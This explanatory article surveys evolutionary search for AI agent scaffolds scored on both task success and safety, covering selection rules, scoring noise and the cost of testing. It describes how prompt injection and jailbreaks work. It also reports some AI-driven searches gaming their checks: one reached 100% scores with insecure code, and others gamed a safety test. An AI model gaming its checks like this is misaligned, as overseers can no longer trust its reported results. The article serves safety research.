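# Evolutionary search for AI agent scaffolds that trade task success against safety

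## Agent scaffolds and the automated search for better ones

An agent scaffold is the program around a language model that turns it into an agent. On its own, the model takes in text and produces text. The scaffold controls what text the model gets, which tools it may use and how multiple calls to it are combined. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold as an executable program that coordinates model calls, keeps intermediate results and connects the model to tools and outside information. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual parts: standing instructions, a set of tools, a loop that calls the model repeatedly, checks that a result must pass, and the logic that connects these parts. Many papers from 2026 call the scaffold a "harness".

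The language model inside the scaffold is called the base model, and engineers can swap one scaffold for another without retraining it. For years people wrote scaffolds by hand, but a second language model, called the designer model, can also write them. The designer model proposes a scaffold, a test program scores it, and the designer model uses the scores in its next proposal. Since 2025, some researchers have scored each design on safety as well as task success.

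### One question, three scaffolds

Du, Li and colleagues (2023) work through a puzzle in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, for a total of 175 + 140 + 280 = 595 gems.

The simplest scaffold sends the question to the model once and returns the reply. In the worked example, one instance of the model set up the wrong equation, tried out values and settled on 225, which a single-call scaffold would return to the user.

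A voting scaffold sends a model the same question several times, with some randomness in text generation, and returns the most common answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this method. If three calls produce 225, 595 and 595, the scaffold returns 595. It discards the wrong answer, 225, without using a call to check it for mistakes.

Debate adds that step by having the scaffold show each instance the others' answers and ask for an updated one. After seeing another solution, the instance that had answered 225 adopted the correct count of 140 rubies but made a new error about the emeralds and answered 560. After one more exchange, it answered 595.

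Du and colleagues ran all three scaffolds on one ChatGPT model. On arithmetic with six two-digit numbers, the single call was right 67.0% of the time, the majority vote 69.0%, and a debate of three instances over two rounds 81.8%. On school word problems, the figures were 77.0%, 81.0% and 85.0%. The reported uncertainties are about two to five points, so debate's lead in arithmetic is clear, but its lead over voting on word problems could be noise. Debate also uses several times as many calls as asking once.

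Safety also varies with the scaffold. In *AgentBreeder*, Rosser and Foerster (2025) scored the same three kinds of scaffold on DROP, a reading test, and on a set of prompts meant to draw out harmful answers.

| Scaffold | Reading score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Single call with step-by-step reasoning | 66.6 ± 5.0 | 29.2 ± 5.6 |
| Several calls with a vote | 66.0 ± 4.4 | 22.8 ± 5.2 |
| Debate | 69.9 ± 4.4 | 36.4 ± 6.0 |

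The reading scores are too close to tell apart. On safety, the 95% intervals for voting and debate do not overlap, although both overlap the interval for the single call. Other hand-written scaffolds in the same test differed more on safety. One that gives the model instances different roles scored 18.0, and one that has the model state general principles before it answers scored 40.8.

### Why safety can change while the model stays the same

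A scaffold can affect safety partly because it controls what the model sees. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models directly and through three scaffolds, scoring more than 60,000 answers in all. One of the scaffolds splits a question into parts, sends them to separate calls and merges the replies. It usually dropped the multiple-choice options when splitting the question, and measured safety fell by an average of 7.3 percentage points. Some of that fall may come from how safety was measured, since changing from multiple-choice to open questions shifted scores by roughly 5 to 20 points even without such a scaffold.

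The scaffold also determines how answers are checked and which actions are allowed. It can send a draft to a second model call for review, or block a file deletion regardless of what the model writes. Models differ in how much of this they need. In *EvoSafeHarness* (2026), a designer model writes security scaffolds for a particular base model and field of use. The paper reports that when the base model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a light policy and two semantic checks were enough to stop every attack on held-out tasks, which were not used in the search. GLM-5, a less safe model, needed more hard-coded barriers and a running record of where each piece of data came from.

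The evidence does not show that scaffolds in general make models less safe. Two of the three scaffolds that Gringras tested moved average safety by less than one point, and the choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, against 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. But the averages hide large differences between models. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the question-cutting scaffold lowered the safety score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, also found mixed results for scientific agents. With the base model fixed, compliance with harmful requests rose in some combinations of model and scaffold, and stayed level or fell in others. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, reports that the choice of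 scaffold matters more for stronger models, because weaker ones did harm under most scaffolds.

Gringras's tests consist of questions and answers. A scaffold can plausibly do more good or harm when an agent handles files, passwords and payments, and the differences measured in such agents are larger.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and attack success

Two kinds of attack recur throughout this research. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse, for example by framing a harmful request as role-play. The attacker is usually the user. In prompt injection, the attacker targets someone else's agent by hiding instructions in something it will read, such as an email, a web page or a configuration file, hoping the agent will follow them instead of the user's.

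The usual measure for both jailbreaks and injections is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, so a lower rate is safer. A jailbreak succeeds if it gets a harmful answer, while an injection has to cause some effect in the real world or a simulated one, such as leaking a password.

In *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) built 128 injection test cases. Each gives the agent an ordinary task and plants a hostile instruction in the task's material. The agent works in a sealed environment with mock services, and every case runs three times. A language model then reads the full record of each run and labels separately whether the agent finished the user's task and whether the attack succeeded. Its attack labels matched fixed, programmed checks in 89.7% of 360 runs, so the attack success rates carry some labelling error.

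The separate labels matter because an agent can complete the user's task and compromise safety in the same run. On OpenClaw, one of the three scaffolds in the study, 59% of runs completed the task and also either carried out the attack or left traces of it in stored data. A developer who checked only task completion would have counted those runs as successes. Results also varied widely between scaffolds that used the same base model. For example, GLM-5.2 released login credentials in OpenClaw but rejected the corresponding request in another scaffold, Nanobot. Bai and colleagues suggest that this is because scaffolds differ in how they present sources, permissions and tools to the model, but they caution that single runs do not prove the cause.

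### From evolving robots to evolving agents

Evolutionary search is much older than language models, and its vocabulary comes from biology. Mouret and Clune (2015) set out the terms in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. A candidate's score is its fitness. Mutation changes a candidate at random, and crossover combines parts of two parents. Selection determines which candidates get offspring, favoring the fitter ones. The method needs only a way to score candidates, so it suits things that no equation describes, including programs that call a language model.

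A known weakness of evolutionary search is that the population tends to settle early on a few similar designs. Mouret and Clune's MAP-Elites algorithm guards against this by keeping the best design of each kind. Suppose the aim is a fast robot. The user chooses features, such as height and weight, and divides their possible values into a grid. The algorithm mutates a copy of a robot from a random cell and measures the new robot's speed, height and weight. It then puts the new robot in the cell that matches its height and weight, if that cell is empty or holds a slower robot. A tall, heavy robot of moderate speed survives as long as no faster robot of similar height and weight appears, and its descendants may do well in other cells.

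Language models changed the mutation step because they can rewrite text sensibly, whereas random edits mostly ruin it. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) used a model to evolve the prompts that the same model would receive. It drew two candidates, scored their prompts on batches of 100 questions, and overwrote the worse candidate with a mutated copy of the better one. It also evolved the instructions for mutating. One evolved prompt, little more than the word "SOLUTION", reached 83.9% on a set of school maths problems, a score that would be hard to predict from reading it. Promptbreeder changed only prompts and left the tools and the order of calls as people had written them.

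Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, opened up the rest of the program. They described any such search by three parts:

- The search space is the set of designs that the method can express. Theirs was Python code, so in principle it contained every possible scaffold.
- The search algorithm determines how the method moves through that space.
- The evaluation function scores each design.

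Their algorithm, Meta Agent Search, starts from an archive of hand-written designs called seed scaffolds. The designer model reads the archive, describes an idea for a new scaffold, writes the code and reviews it twice for novelty. The program then tests the scaffold on a small set of tasks, with up to five rounds of repair if the code fails, and adds it to the archive with its score. Even weak designs stay in the archive. In a run on visual puzzles, the best scaffold combined ideas about feedback that first appeared in the fifth, eleventh and twelfth rounds, none of which had scored especially well at the time.

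GPT-4 was the designer model and GPT-3.5 the base model. On held-out maths questions, the best scaffold from the search got 53.4% right, against 39.0% for the best hand-written one, which was debate. On reading comprehension it scored 79.4 against 65.8. The gains on science and general knowledge questions were only three to four points, and the authors suspected that the base model lacked the knowledge. Both models are long out of date, so the size of the gains is only of historical interest, but the search loop is still in use. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) summarises the loop as sampling, evaluating and iterating, and names two other systems that use it, AutoFlow and Weak-for-Strong. Each run in the experiments by Luo and colleagues makes 80 proposals.

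Hu and colleagues listed safety among the things an evaluation function could score, but they scored only task performance. They took safety measures only for the experiment itself, running the generated code in isolated containers and inspecting it by hand. For future work, they suggested searching with several objectives and maintaining a diverse set of designs more carefully, as MAP-Elites does. Rosser and Foerster took up both suggestions the following year.

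### When one design is better than another

When designs are scored on two objectives, it may be unclear which design is better. The standard way to compare them is Pareto dominance. One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of designs found so far that none of the others dominates.

Bai and colleagues report a real example with three scaffolds: OpenClaw, Hermes and Nanobot. Each cell below gives the percentage of user tasks completed, then the attack success rate, also in per cent. The last column follows from the definition.

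| Base model | OpenClaw | Hermes | Nanobot | Pareto front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 95.3 / 54.7 | 96.8 / 23.8 | 92.9 / 12.6 | Hermes, Nanobot |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.5 / 54.0 | 97.6 / 65.4 | 80.0 / 37.3 | all three |
| MiniMax M3 | 94.3 / 31.2 | 96.1 / 14.8 | 82.7 / 26.8 | Hermes |
| Kimi K2.6 | 97.1 / 80.9 | 93.8 / 65.6 | 94.6 / 55.2 | OpenClaw, Nanobot |

With GLM-5.2, Hermes dominates OpenClaw because it completes more tasks and lets fewer attacks through. The choice between Hermes and Nanobot depends on what the user values, since Nanobot is safer but Hermes completes slightly more tasks. The difference in task completion is 3.9 points, as large as the standard deviation between repeated runs on Nanobot, so chance may account for part of it. If Nanobot were actually as capable as Hermes, it would dominate both other scaffolds and be the only one on the Pareto front.

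The other rows show that the trade-off depends on the base model. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, every gain in safety comes with some loss of task success. With MiniMax M3, Hermes is the best of these three scaffolds on both measures, so choosing among them involves no trade-off.

A search that rewards both task success and safety could find scaffolds that dominate the ones it started from, or it could only trade one goal for the other. Yu and colleagues point out that a scaffold can pass more functional tests because it relaxes a check, or become more secure because it rejects behaviour that the task requires. On the secure-coding tests they used, though, better scaffolds often improved function and security together. Distinguishing improvement from a trade requires comparing the fronts before and after the search, on tasks that the search never used.

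## How an evolutionary search over scaffolds runs

AgentBreeder, which Rosser and Foerster presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, combines the Meta Agent Search loop with the MAP-Elites idea of keeping the best design of each kind. A user can set it to reward task success alone or combined with either safety or unsafe behaviour. The steps are nearly the same for each reward, so this section uses the search for both success and safety as its example.

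The search starts from seven seed scaffolds: the single call, the vote, the debate, the version with assigned roles, the version with general principles, one that revises its own draft, and one that produces several deliberately different answers and combines them. The designer model writes ten new scaffolds in each generation, so a run of 20 generations adds 200 scaffolds.

Rosser and Foerster used Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) as the designer model and GPT-4o mini (July 2024 version) as the base model inside every scaffold. Both models are far behind current ones, so AgentBreeder's scores may not hold for today's agents.

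### One design through one generation

The example below follows a run in its sixth generation that measures capability on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The design and scores are invented, but the steps are AgentBreeder's.

The program first chooses between mutation and crossover. It is twice as likely to choose mutation, because Rosser and Foerster found in trials that the search converged faster that way. If it chooses mutation, it randomly draws a parent from the eligible designs and one of 25 short instructions that Rosser and Foerster wrote. Eighteen of the instructions aim at capability, for example by restating the question before answering or changing the number of debate rounds. The other seven aim at safety, and a search that does not reward safety omits them. For example, the parent might be a debate between three instances of the model, and the instruction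 might be to create an agent that weighs how decisions affect human well-being.

The designer model gets the parent's code, the reasoning behind it and the instruction. It writes a scaffold in which a fourth instance, the overseer, reads the debaters' final answers and replaces a harmful one with a refusal. As in Meta Agent Search, the designer model then reviews its work twice, but here it also checks the code against examples of common errors. It gets up to three attempts to repair a scaffold that crashes. Crossover works the same way, except that the designer model starts with two parents.

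When the next generation begins, the program scores the new design on a sample of MMLU questions and on 100 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. Suppose the new design scores 50 for capability and 47 for safety, compared with 52 and 36 for its parent.

The program next finds similar designs to compare it with. An embedding model converts each scaffold's name and code into a list of 12 numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. A clustering procedure then starts with every design in its own group and keeps merging the closest groups until none are within a distance of 0.7 of each other. Rosser and Foerster chose that threshold as a compromise. A much lower threshold would leave most designs alone in their groups with nothing to compete against, and selection would stop working. If it were much higher, nearly all designs would compete in one group, and a few similar ones would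 supply all the parents.

Within each group, the program finds the Pareto front, and only designs on a front may breed.

| Imaginary design | Group | Capability | Safety | May breed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (the parent) | debates | 52 | 36 | yes |
| Debate with overseer | debates | 50 | 47 | yes |
| Debate with four rounds | debates | 48 | 41 | no |
| Vote on a restated question | votes | 49 | 30 | yes |

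The debate with an overseer dominates the four-round debate, so the four-round debate produces no offspring. The overseer design also beats the vote on both measures, but the program doesn't compare them because they belong to different groups. Grouping therefore protects a lagging family of designs, as the grid does in MAP-Elites. The four-round debate also stays in the population, and because the program regroups all designs in every generation, it could still produce offspring later if it ends up in a group without the overseer design. In a search that rewards capability alone, each group's front shrinks to its single best design.

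AgentBreeder found a design called the Optimized-Hierarchical-Expert-Panel, which makes 11 model calls for each question, four of which cannot affect the result. Experts in physics, biology and chemistry each analyse the question, a devil's advocate challenges each analysis, and each expert then answers again. A synthesis expert combines the views, and a validator gives the final answer. But agents in AgentBreeder see only the messages that the code posts to a shared meeting, and this design's code never posts the three revised answers or the synthesis. The self-reviews did not remove these calls, and selection on scores alone does not penalise them.

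### What the designer model may change

AgentBreeder's designer model writes a single Python function that takes a task and the required answer format and returns the answer as a string. The rest of the code stays fixed, including the code that creates agents and lets them exchange messages. This setup is enough for exam questions, which need only one answer. An agent that sends email or edits files also needs tools, and its safety depends partly on which parts of the system can use which tools.

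Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026), in *MaMa*, therefore gave the search space more structure. Their designer model specifies a set of agents, a set of tools and a graph of which agents can communicate directly. Each agent has a name, a short description, standing instructions and its own tools. They gave up free-form Python because it often led to designs that mixed up agents and tools. That would be a particular problem in their search, which needs a clear count of agents because an attacker takes over a fixed number of them. The structure allows less freedom, since the definition has no place for custom control flow between the agents.

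Yu and colleagues instead let the search change a whole code repository. Their test program needs one fixed entry point, but the search can change everything behind it, including the prompts, the tools, the loop that calls the model and the code that sends requests to it. The seed is a plain agent that can read and write files and run commands.

The designer model edits this repository instead of writing a new one each time. It first reads logs of the parent's failures and writes a diagnosis. Then it makes one or more edits in sequence, each confined to one kind of component, such as tools or control flow. If an edit changes a file outside the directories for that component, the program reverts the file.

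A larger search space also creates more ways to break a scaffold. Yu and colleagues warn that a fault in the tool-calling code can go unnoticed and give a whole generation zero on both objectives. Each new version must therefore pass a series of quick checks before the expensive tests begin. One check looks for missing self-tests, because deleting a failing test is the easiest way to get past it. If a version fails, it gets one repair attempt, and the program discards it if it fails again.

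The search space also limits how a scaffold can become safer. In AgentBreeder, it can do so only through better prompts, extra calls or a filter on the answer. MaMa's designer model can also take a tool away from an agent or cut the link between two agents. In Harmony Harness, the designer model can build a tool that compiles and runs the agent's code before the agent submits it.

### Different code, similar behaviour

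Scaffolds have no features as obvious as a robot's height and weight to classify them by. Comparing their code can be misleading, because two repositories that look very different can behave alike, and a small change to a prompt or a check can alter behaviour a great deal.

Yu and colleagues examined this problem with 137 scaffolds from their searches on BaxBench, a test in which agents write the server side of web applications. They measured the code distance between two scaffolds by how much their short code sequences, syntax structure and whole lines overlapped. For the 31 scaffolds that had scores, they compared code distance with objective distance, which is how far apart two scaffolds were on functionality and security, each scored from 0 to 1. Across 465 pairs, the correlation was +0.03, or practically zero. Some pairs with a code distance of zero had an objective distance of up to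 0.9.

The number of distinct designs depended on the threshold for counting two scaffolds as different. The 137 scaffolds counted as 112 designs under a very strict threshold and nine under a looser one. Much of the difference between scaffolds was rewording. The average distance was 0.42 for short runs of code and 0.43 for lines, but only 0.16 for syntax structure, which ignores the wording of prompts. Code measures also don't capture choices that a scaffold makes while it runs. One evolved scaffold planned seven different workflows over 28 tasks but counted as one design.

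The correlation comes from a small sample that includes only scaffolds that survived long enough to be tested. The search set contained just 28 tasks, so the scores were noisy, which could hide a weak relation between code and results. Yu and colleagues did not test embeddings like AgentBreeder's, but those are also computed from names and code, so AgentBreeder's groups may partly reflect wording.

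A better measure of diversity would compare behaviour directly, and Yu and colleagues suggest looking at the workflows that scaffolds plan, the tools they call or the tasks they pass. Their own search keeps designs that suit different preferences between functionality and security, whatever their code looks like, and does not rely on a measure of diversity.

### Luck in the scores

Every score in a search is an estimate from a limited sample. If a scaffold would pass half of all questions in the long run, its score on 100 questions has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 10 points either way. When two such scaffolds are scored on separate samples of 100 questions, the interval for their difference extends about 14 points either way, because both scores contain sampling error. Narrowing that interval to 3 points either way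 would take more than 2,000 questions for each scaffold.

Selection makes the problem worse because it favours lucky designs. If all 200 designs in a run were equally good and their errors were independent and normally distributed, the largest error would average about 2.75 standard errors. The best-looking design would then appear about 14 points better than it is. Real designs differ in quality and often fail the same questions, so the actual inflation is probably smaller. Still, a search could show a large gain on its own test questions without making any progress.

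Rosser and Foerster retested their chosen scaffolds on 250 held-out samples. This corrects reported scores that were inflated by luck, but it doesn't undo luck's effect on the search. AgentBreeder scores each design only once, when it is new, so a lucky design keeps its inflated score for the rest of the run and can stop better designs in its group from breeding.

Rosser and Foerster also changed the mix of questions to make real differences between scaffolds easier to see. Before the search, they ran the single-call scaffold on 1,000 questions. In each generation, the program draws half of its test questions from those that this scaffold answered correctly and half from those it got wrong.

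The benefit is clearest on an easy test such as MMLU, where the single-call scaffold gets 80% right. Suppose a new design fixes one in ten of that scaffold's failures and breaks nothing. An ordinary sample of 100 questions contains about 20 failures, so the design gains 2 points, with a standard error of about 4. A balanced sample of the same size contains 50 failures, so the design gains 5 points, with a standard error of at most 5. Relative to its standard error, the gain is at least twice as large in the balanced sample.

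On a hard test, balancing can make improvements harder to see. The single-call scaffold gets only 31% right on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Balancing replaces some of the questions it fails with ones it already gets right, which leaves a new design less room to improve. The single-call scaffold should also score near 50% on any balanced sample, so scores from the search are not ordinary pass rates. Readers can compare only the held-out scores with results from other work.

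### Where to spend the testing budget

More questions would reduce the noise, but testing already accounts for most of the cost. Rosser and Foerster paid about $600 for three 20-generation runs that rewarded both capability and safety, including the final evaluations. About $500 went to GPT-4o mini and $100 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The runs produced 600 designs, at roughly a dollar per design. Three runs of the same length that rewarded only capability cost about $400.

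In October 2026, Luo and colleagues examined how best to use a limited testing budget. They ran two search programs, ShinkaEvolve and AdaEvolve, on four tests: DROP, HotpotQA (questions that require several documents), HoVer (checking claims against evidence) and IFBench (following precise instructions). DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the designer model and Qwen3.5-9B was the base model. They gave each search 300 questions and evaluated the scaffold it returned on a separate set of about 300. They ran every setting three times.

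Runs that had tested every design on all 300 questions made it possible to check how well a 60-question test would have ranked the same designs. The difficult cases are pairs whose full scores differ by no more than three points. When each design got its own random set of 60 questions, the shorter test put 62.6% of these pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving all designs the same random questions raised this to 64.9%. Giving them all the same informative questions, those that some designs pass and others fail, produced the best result, 73.2%.

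Shared questions help because similar designs tend to pass and fail the same ones. For designs A and B on the same k questions, the variance of the difference between their scores is

(σ²_A + σ²_B − 2σ_AB) / k

where σ²_A and σ²_B are the variances of their results on single questions and σ_AB is the covariance between them. With separate samples, the covariance term disappears. Suppose both designs pass half of the questions and their results have a correlation of 0.8. On 60 questions, sharing them cuts the standard error of the difference from 9.1 points to 4.1.

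Luo and colleagues built a method called EvalAlloc on these findings. It tests the first ten designs on all 300 questions and uses the results to pick informative ones. Each later design answers only 60 questions, 54 of which are the same for every design, and a statistical model estimates how it would do on the rest. The search uses 30% of the budget that full testing would need. Afterward, the method chooses a winner through elimination rounds. All designs answer 30 questions, the best 30 designs go on to 60 questions, the best 15 to 120, and the best eight to all 300. The method reuses any answers it already has.

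The table gives average scores on the held-out test sets, in per cent. The cost is the number of test runs used, as a share of the number needed to try every proposal on all 300 questions.

| How the search tests designs | ShinkaEvolve score | Cost | AdaEvolve score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests; return the last working design | 50.4 | 0% | 59.1 | 0% |
| No tests during the search; knockout at the end | 67.8 | 22% | 64.0 | 23% |
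| A random half of the questions | 69.1 | 42% | 68.9 | 49% |
| A fifth of the questions, then all of them for promising designs | 69.5 | 47% | 70.1 | 56% |
| All questions for every design | 69.7 | 84% | 70.9 | 99% |
| EvalAlloc | 70.8 | 44% | 72.3 | 46% |

EvalAlloc leads full testing by only a little over one point, and repeated runs varied by more than that. On HoVer, for example, the standard deviation between its ShinkaEvolve runs was 8.5 points. It is safer to conclude that EvalAlloc does about as well as full testing with roughly half the test runs. Cost can fall by less than the number of runs does. With ShinkaEvolve, EvalAlloc needed 52% of the test runs but 65% of the tokens, partly because better scaffolds tend to use more tokens per question.

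Guiding the search and choosing the final design need different kinds of testing because their errors have different consequences. A scoring error during the search may make a mediocre scaffold a parent, but later proposals can start from other parents. On DROP and HotpotQA, designs improved about as well when the search used a random subset of the questions as when it used all of them, but they improved little without any feedback. Rough scores are therefore enough to guide the search, as long as they are comparable between designs.

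Extra questions help most in the final choice, which happens only once. The leading designs often have similar scores, and those at the top are the most likely to have been lucky. When Luo and colleagues removed the final contest from EvalAlloc on ShinkaEvolve, the average score fell by 1.7 points. Replacing informative questions with random ones lowered it by 2.9 points, but that change affected both the search and the final choice.

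Choosing the final scaffold carefully can make up for much of what a search loses by running without feedback. With ShinkaEvolve, the knockout raised the average from 50.4 to 67.8. Some of this gain probably came from avoiding broken scaffolds, since the untested HotpotQA runs varied so widely that at least one must have produced a very poor scaffold. With AdaEvolve, the knockout added less than five points, and most of the remaining gap to EvalAlloc closed only when the search also had feedback.

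Luo and colleagues scored only task success. A search that also rewards safety must split each design's tests between ordinary questions and attack prompts, and the most informative tests for one objective may reveal little about the other. The knockout also needs a single ranking of designs, which two scores do not provide.

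## How task success and safety are measured and combined

Several rules can combine task success and safety scores into a ranking of designs, and another keeps a set of designs instead of ranking them. The results of all these rules depend on the underlying scores, and these searches have defined "safety" in at least four ways.

### Four meanings of safety

AgentBreeder scores how a scaffold answers harmful questions wrapped in various jailbreaks, which come from the safety test SALAD-Bench. Rosser and Foerster rewrote Anthropic's constitution, a list of principles for its Claude models, as yes/no questions. A judge model given the principles then rates each of the scaffold's answers.

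The safety test covers only text. The scaffold handles no files or payments, and its score depends only on its final answers, not on the messages its model instances exchange. Rosser and Foerster call such black-box testing a key limitation because it can miss risks in how agents interact with each other and with tools. The score also doesn't measure usefulness, so a scaffold that refuses every request scores as safe.

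*Evolution Under Fire* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures resistance to prompt injection. In its main test, AgentDyn, some tasks require the agent to follow instructions it finds in outside material, so it cannot pass by ignoring everything it reads. Programmed checks determine whether the agent finished the user's task and whether the attacker reached their goal. The attack success rate does not measure how the agent handles harmful requests from the user or accidents without an attacker. An injection that diverts the agent for a few steps and then fails counts as a failed attack.

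Yu and colleagues treat safety as a property of the code that the agent writes. One of their tests, SecRepoBench, removes a region of code from a real C or C++ project and has the agent fill it in. The test program runs the project's unit tests, then tries an exploit for a known vulnerability. The code counts as secure if the exploit fails. The agent never sees the exploit. However, the test doesn't detect other vulnerabilities in the same code or anything risky the agent does while writing it. Code can also pass the security check by omitting the feature that the exploit needs, so the security score means little without the functional tests.

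MaMa measures the harm done when an attacker controls part of the system. An adversary model overwrites one agent's instructions, and a judge model rates the resulting actions from one to five, with higher scores for safer runs. The adversary makes 25 attempts against each design and returns the five most damaging attacks, so a design may score well because the adversary missed its weak point. Nöther and colleagues argue that a system built to withstand this attacker is likely to withstand weaker ones. That is plausible for attackers who work through a single agent, but the score does not reflect how likely a takeover is.

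A safety gain on one of these measures may not carry over to another. A filter on the final answer can stop a jailbreak but not stop the agent from following instructions in an email to send out a password, because the agent sends the password before there is a final answer to filter.

### Model judges and executed checks

A model judge can assess things that no program can test, such as whether advice is harmful, but it makes mistakes. Nöther and colleagues compared their judges with human labels on 50 randomly chosen episodes. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The safety judge scored 0.88 and the task quality judge scored 0.80.

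That agreement is strong, but it was measured on few episodes and may overstate how reliable the judge is during a search. Selection favours designs that the judge rated too high, just as it favours lucky ones, so overly generous ratings are likely to be more common among the winners than in a random sample.

An agent's reassuring explanation can't change the result of an executed check, because the exploit either works or it doesn't. But someone has to write a check for every task, and the checks are slow to run. Yu and colleagues report that building and attacking the code took up most of their experiments' running time.

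A search can also game executed checks. In one of Yu and colleagues' variants, the designer model read the grader's raw error output, and the program accepted any new scaffold whose functional pass rate did not fall. The search reported 100% on both functionality and security for its 30 tasks, but Yu and colleagues inspected the code and found that it was not secure. They had locked the grading files, so the scaffold could not have altered them. They blame the acceptance rule, which relied on scores from the same tasks that gave the designer model its feedback. Running a real exploit gives better evidence than a judge's opinion, but only on tasks that the search has not used.

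### Four rules applied to three designs

Suppose a search has found three scaffolds, scored from 0 to 1 on task success and safety: A (0.9, 0.2), B (0.5, 0.5) and C (0.2, 0.9). Whether the search keeps B, the compromise, depends on its selection rule.

The simplest rule is the weighted sum. If a is task success, s is safety and w is the weight on task success, the search maximises

w·a + (1 − w)·s

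MaMa maximises quality plus η times safety under the strongest attacks found, with η set to 1. Both scores run from one to five, so one extra point of quality offsets one lost point of safety. Rosser and Foerster use Pareto fronts to choose parents, but the "best" scaffold they report from each run is the one with the highest sum of scores, excluding those that gamed the safety test.

No weighted sum picks B. With equal weights, A and C both score 0.55 and B scores 0.50. More weight on task success raises A's total and more weight on safety raises C's, while B's stays at 0.50, so A or C always scores higher. On a plot of the two scores, B lies below the straight line from A to C. A front that curves inward like this is called non-convex, and weighted sums miss the designs on the inward curve.

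Measured trade-off fronts don't always curve inward, so a weighted sum of task success and safety can be highest for a scaffold in the middle. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the base model, Bai and colleagues found that OpenClaw came between Hermes and Nanobot on both task completion and attack success. If safety is 100 minus the attack success rate, OpenClaw has the highest weighted sum for any weight on task completion between about 0.54 and 0.79.

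A hard constraint sets a limit on one score and maximises the other:

maximise a, subject to s ≥ c

With a limit of c = 0.45, the rule excludes A and picks B, which has higher task success than C. Any limit above 0.2 and up to 0.5 gives the same result, but a limit of 0.6 would pick C, so the person who sets the limit largely decides the outcome.

Pareto selection keeps all three designs, because none dominates another, and draws parents from among them. Wang and colleagues add an allowance for luck. Before each choice, their program replaces every measured success rate with a random draw from the distribution

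Beta(successes + 1, failures + 1)

and computes the front from the draws. For a design that passed 5 of 10 tests, the draws have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. For one that passed 280 of 560, it is about 2. A design with few tests thus moves on and off the front from one draw to the next, so one lucky score does less damage than in AgentBreeder.

The weighted Tchebycheff rule looks at how far each design falls short of the best value seen so far on each objective. These best values form the ideal point, here (0.9, 0.9), which no actual design needs to reach. With z_a and z_s for its two coordinates and λ for the weight on task success, the rule picks the design with the lowest value of

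max[ λ(z_a − a), (1 − λ)(z_s − s) ]

With equal weights, A's larger shortfall is 0.7 on safety, which gives 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. C gets the same value from its shortfall on task success. B falls short by 0.4 on both, which gives 0.20, so B wins, as it does for any λ between about 0.36 and 0.64.

| Rule | A (0.9, 0.2) | B (0.5, 0.5) | C (0.2, 0.9) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum, higher is better | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 | A or C |
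| Most task success with safety of at least 0.45 | excluded | 0.5 | 0.2 | B |
| Pareto selection | kept | kept | kept | all three |
| Equal-weight Tchebycheff, lower is better | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.35 | B |

Yu and colleagues apply the Tchebycheff rule with several pairs of weights at once, ranging from mostly functionality to mostly security, and keep the best scaffold found for each pair. A new scaffold can replace the current best only for pairs with weights similar to those it was generated for, and for at most two of them. The search therefore keeps a more secure scaffold even if it would lose to a more functional one under other weights.

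Using several pairs of weights also fixes a flaw in the rule. Suppose the search finds a design D at (0.5, 0.8), which dominates B. With equal weights, D and B tie at 0.20, because they have the same shortfall on task success and the rule ignores the smaller shortfall. The program replaces a scaffold only when the new value is strictly lower, so D would not replace B. With a weight of one third on task success and two thirds on safety, D scores 0.13 against B's 0.27 and replaces it.

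The rule allows trades between objectives and favours those that help whichever objective has the largest weighted shortfall. For example, replacing A with B reduces task success by 0.4, but the rule accepts the change because the Tchebycheff value falls from 0.35 to 0.20. Yu and colleagues' statement that the rule does not accept a scaffold that improves one objective by giving up the other is therefore too strong.

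When the search ends, Yu and colleagues choose one scaffold for further tests, the one whose lower score is highest. This is the equal-weight Tchebycheff rule with (1, 1) as the ideal point, since minimizing the larger shortfall from 1 is the same as maximizing the lower score. Among A, B and C, the rule again selects B.

### Hypervolume: one number for a whole front

A search that keeps a front also needs a way to tell whether the front has improved. The usual measure is hypervolume, the area of all score pairs that some design on the front equals or beats. To calculate it from the origin, sort the designs by falling task success and add up

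(a₁ − a₂)·s₁ + (a₂ − a₃)·s₂ + a₃·s₃

The hypervolume for A, B and C is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.41. Without B it would be 0.32, so finding a compromise that no weighted sum would pick still raises the search's score.

A set of designs with a larger hypervolume can still be worse for some users. A single design at (0.7, 0.7) has a hypervolume of 0.49, more than the three designs together, but a user who needs task success of 0.9 would still prefer A.

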